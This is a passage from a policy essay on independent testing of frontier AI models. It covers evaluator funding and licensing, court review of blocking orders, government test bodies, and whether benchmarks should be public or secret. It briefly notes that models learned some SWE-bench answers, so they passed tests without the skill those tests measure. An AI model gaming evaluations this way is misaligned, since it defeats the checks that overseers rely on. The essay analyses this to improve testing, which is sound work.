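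Their remedy is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. Funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. This is a good division because it keeps companies from setting the pass mark, the part of a dispute that cannot be settled with data. They also want each company to commit to funding and access together for several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

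Who assigns the evaluator may matter as much as who pays. In its June framework, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient assessor, and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random. The draft bill would not require licences and would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require licences.

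The argument for using a court is that a judge has to hear both sides, whereas the order against Fable 5 came in a letter that gave no details. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

But the court would not have to give any weight to the judgment of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The requirement of imminent harm could also exclude a model that helps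 someone begin a year-long weapons project.

The June framework suggests a better compromise for emergencies. The government could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A developer would lose some sales if the government was wrong, but the government would have to prove its case by a known date.

### What has happened since the proposals

Hassabis hoped his standards body would be working before the end of 2026. Within days of his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Kahn, the SEC would oversee the new body. The accord the White House signed with six companies in September is looser, since each company chooses its own auditor and none of the dated commitments creates a shared body to settle disagreements.

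Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of its bill that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". It also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate AI safety bill, the only one Semafor thought could pass before 2027.

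Taylor's plan depends on CAISI, which had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. The arrangements that did begin this autumn put outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI but leave the release decision with the developer.

### Public tests and secret ones

A public test lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets developers train for it and may show attackers what to try. Because SWE-bench was public, outside engineers could examine its tasks and prove that some were faulty, but models also learned some of the answers.

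The classified cyber benchmark that the National Security Agency (NSA) leads should be much harder to train for. But if 30 percent of its tasks wrongly rejected working attacks, developers and outside researchers would have little chance of finding out. The agency could then underestimate how dangerous a model is and clear it.

Taylor answers the worry about attackers by pointing to cryptography. NIST chooses encryption standards through open competitions, in which anyone may study a proposed method and try to break it. People trust the chosen standards partly because many experts have publicly tried to break them.

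HAWK, which was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist attacks by quantum computers, shows how this can work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, July 29, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

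Because HAWK's design was public, an outsider could find the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. The designers could check the attack themselves, so nobody needed a referee to decide who was right. But experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, so people can miss a flaw for a long time even when a design is public.

Cryptography is also an imperfect comparison. Cryptographers publish their methods while users keep their keys secret, and a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. A benchmark's questions are more like the keys, because a model that has seen them can pass without the skill they are meant to test. The comparison therefore supports publishing how a test works and how testers score it, but not the questions currently in use. It is weakest in biology, where a detailed test question could help someone make a weapon.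 Taylor nonetheless lists biodefence among the first areas for public tests, along with child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material.

Several designs combine some benefits of both. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the government to define these levels before the first sensitive result appears, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

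A testing body could also publish questions after it stops using them, leaving out any that remain dangerous. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every quarter, which would produce a regular supply of retired questions. If the body published a digital fingerprint of each set on first use, outsiders could later confirm that it had not changed the questions after seeing the scores.

If a benchmark's questions must stay secret, a second team with security clearance could check a random sample by solving each task from its instructions alone, as Scale AI's engineers did. If 30 of 100 sampled tasks were faulty, the share in the whole benchmark would probably be between about 21 and 39 percent. That estimate is precise enough to show that the benchmark needs repair, and the team could publish it without revealing any tasks.
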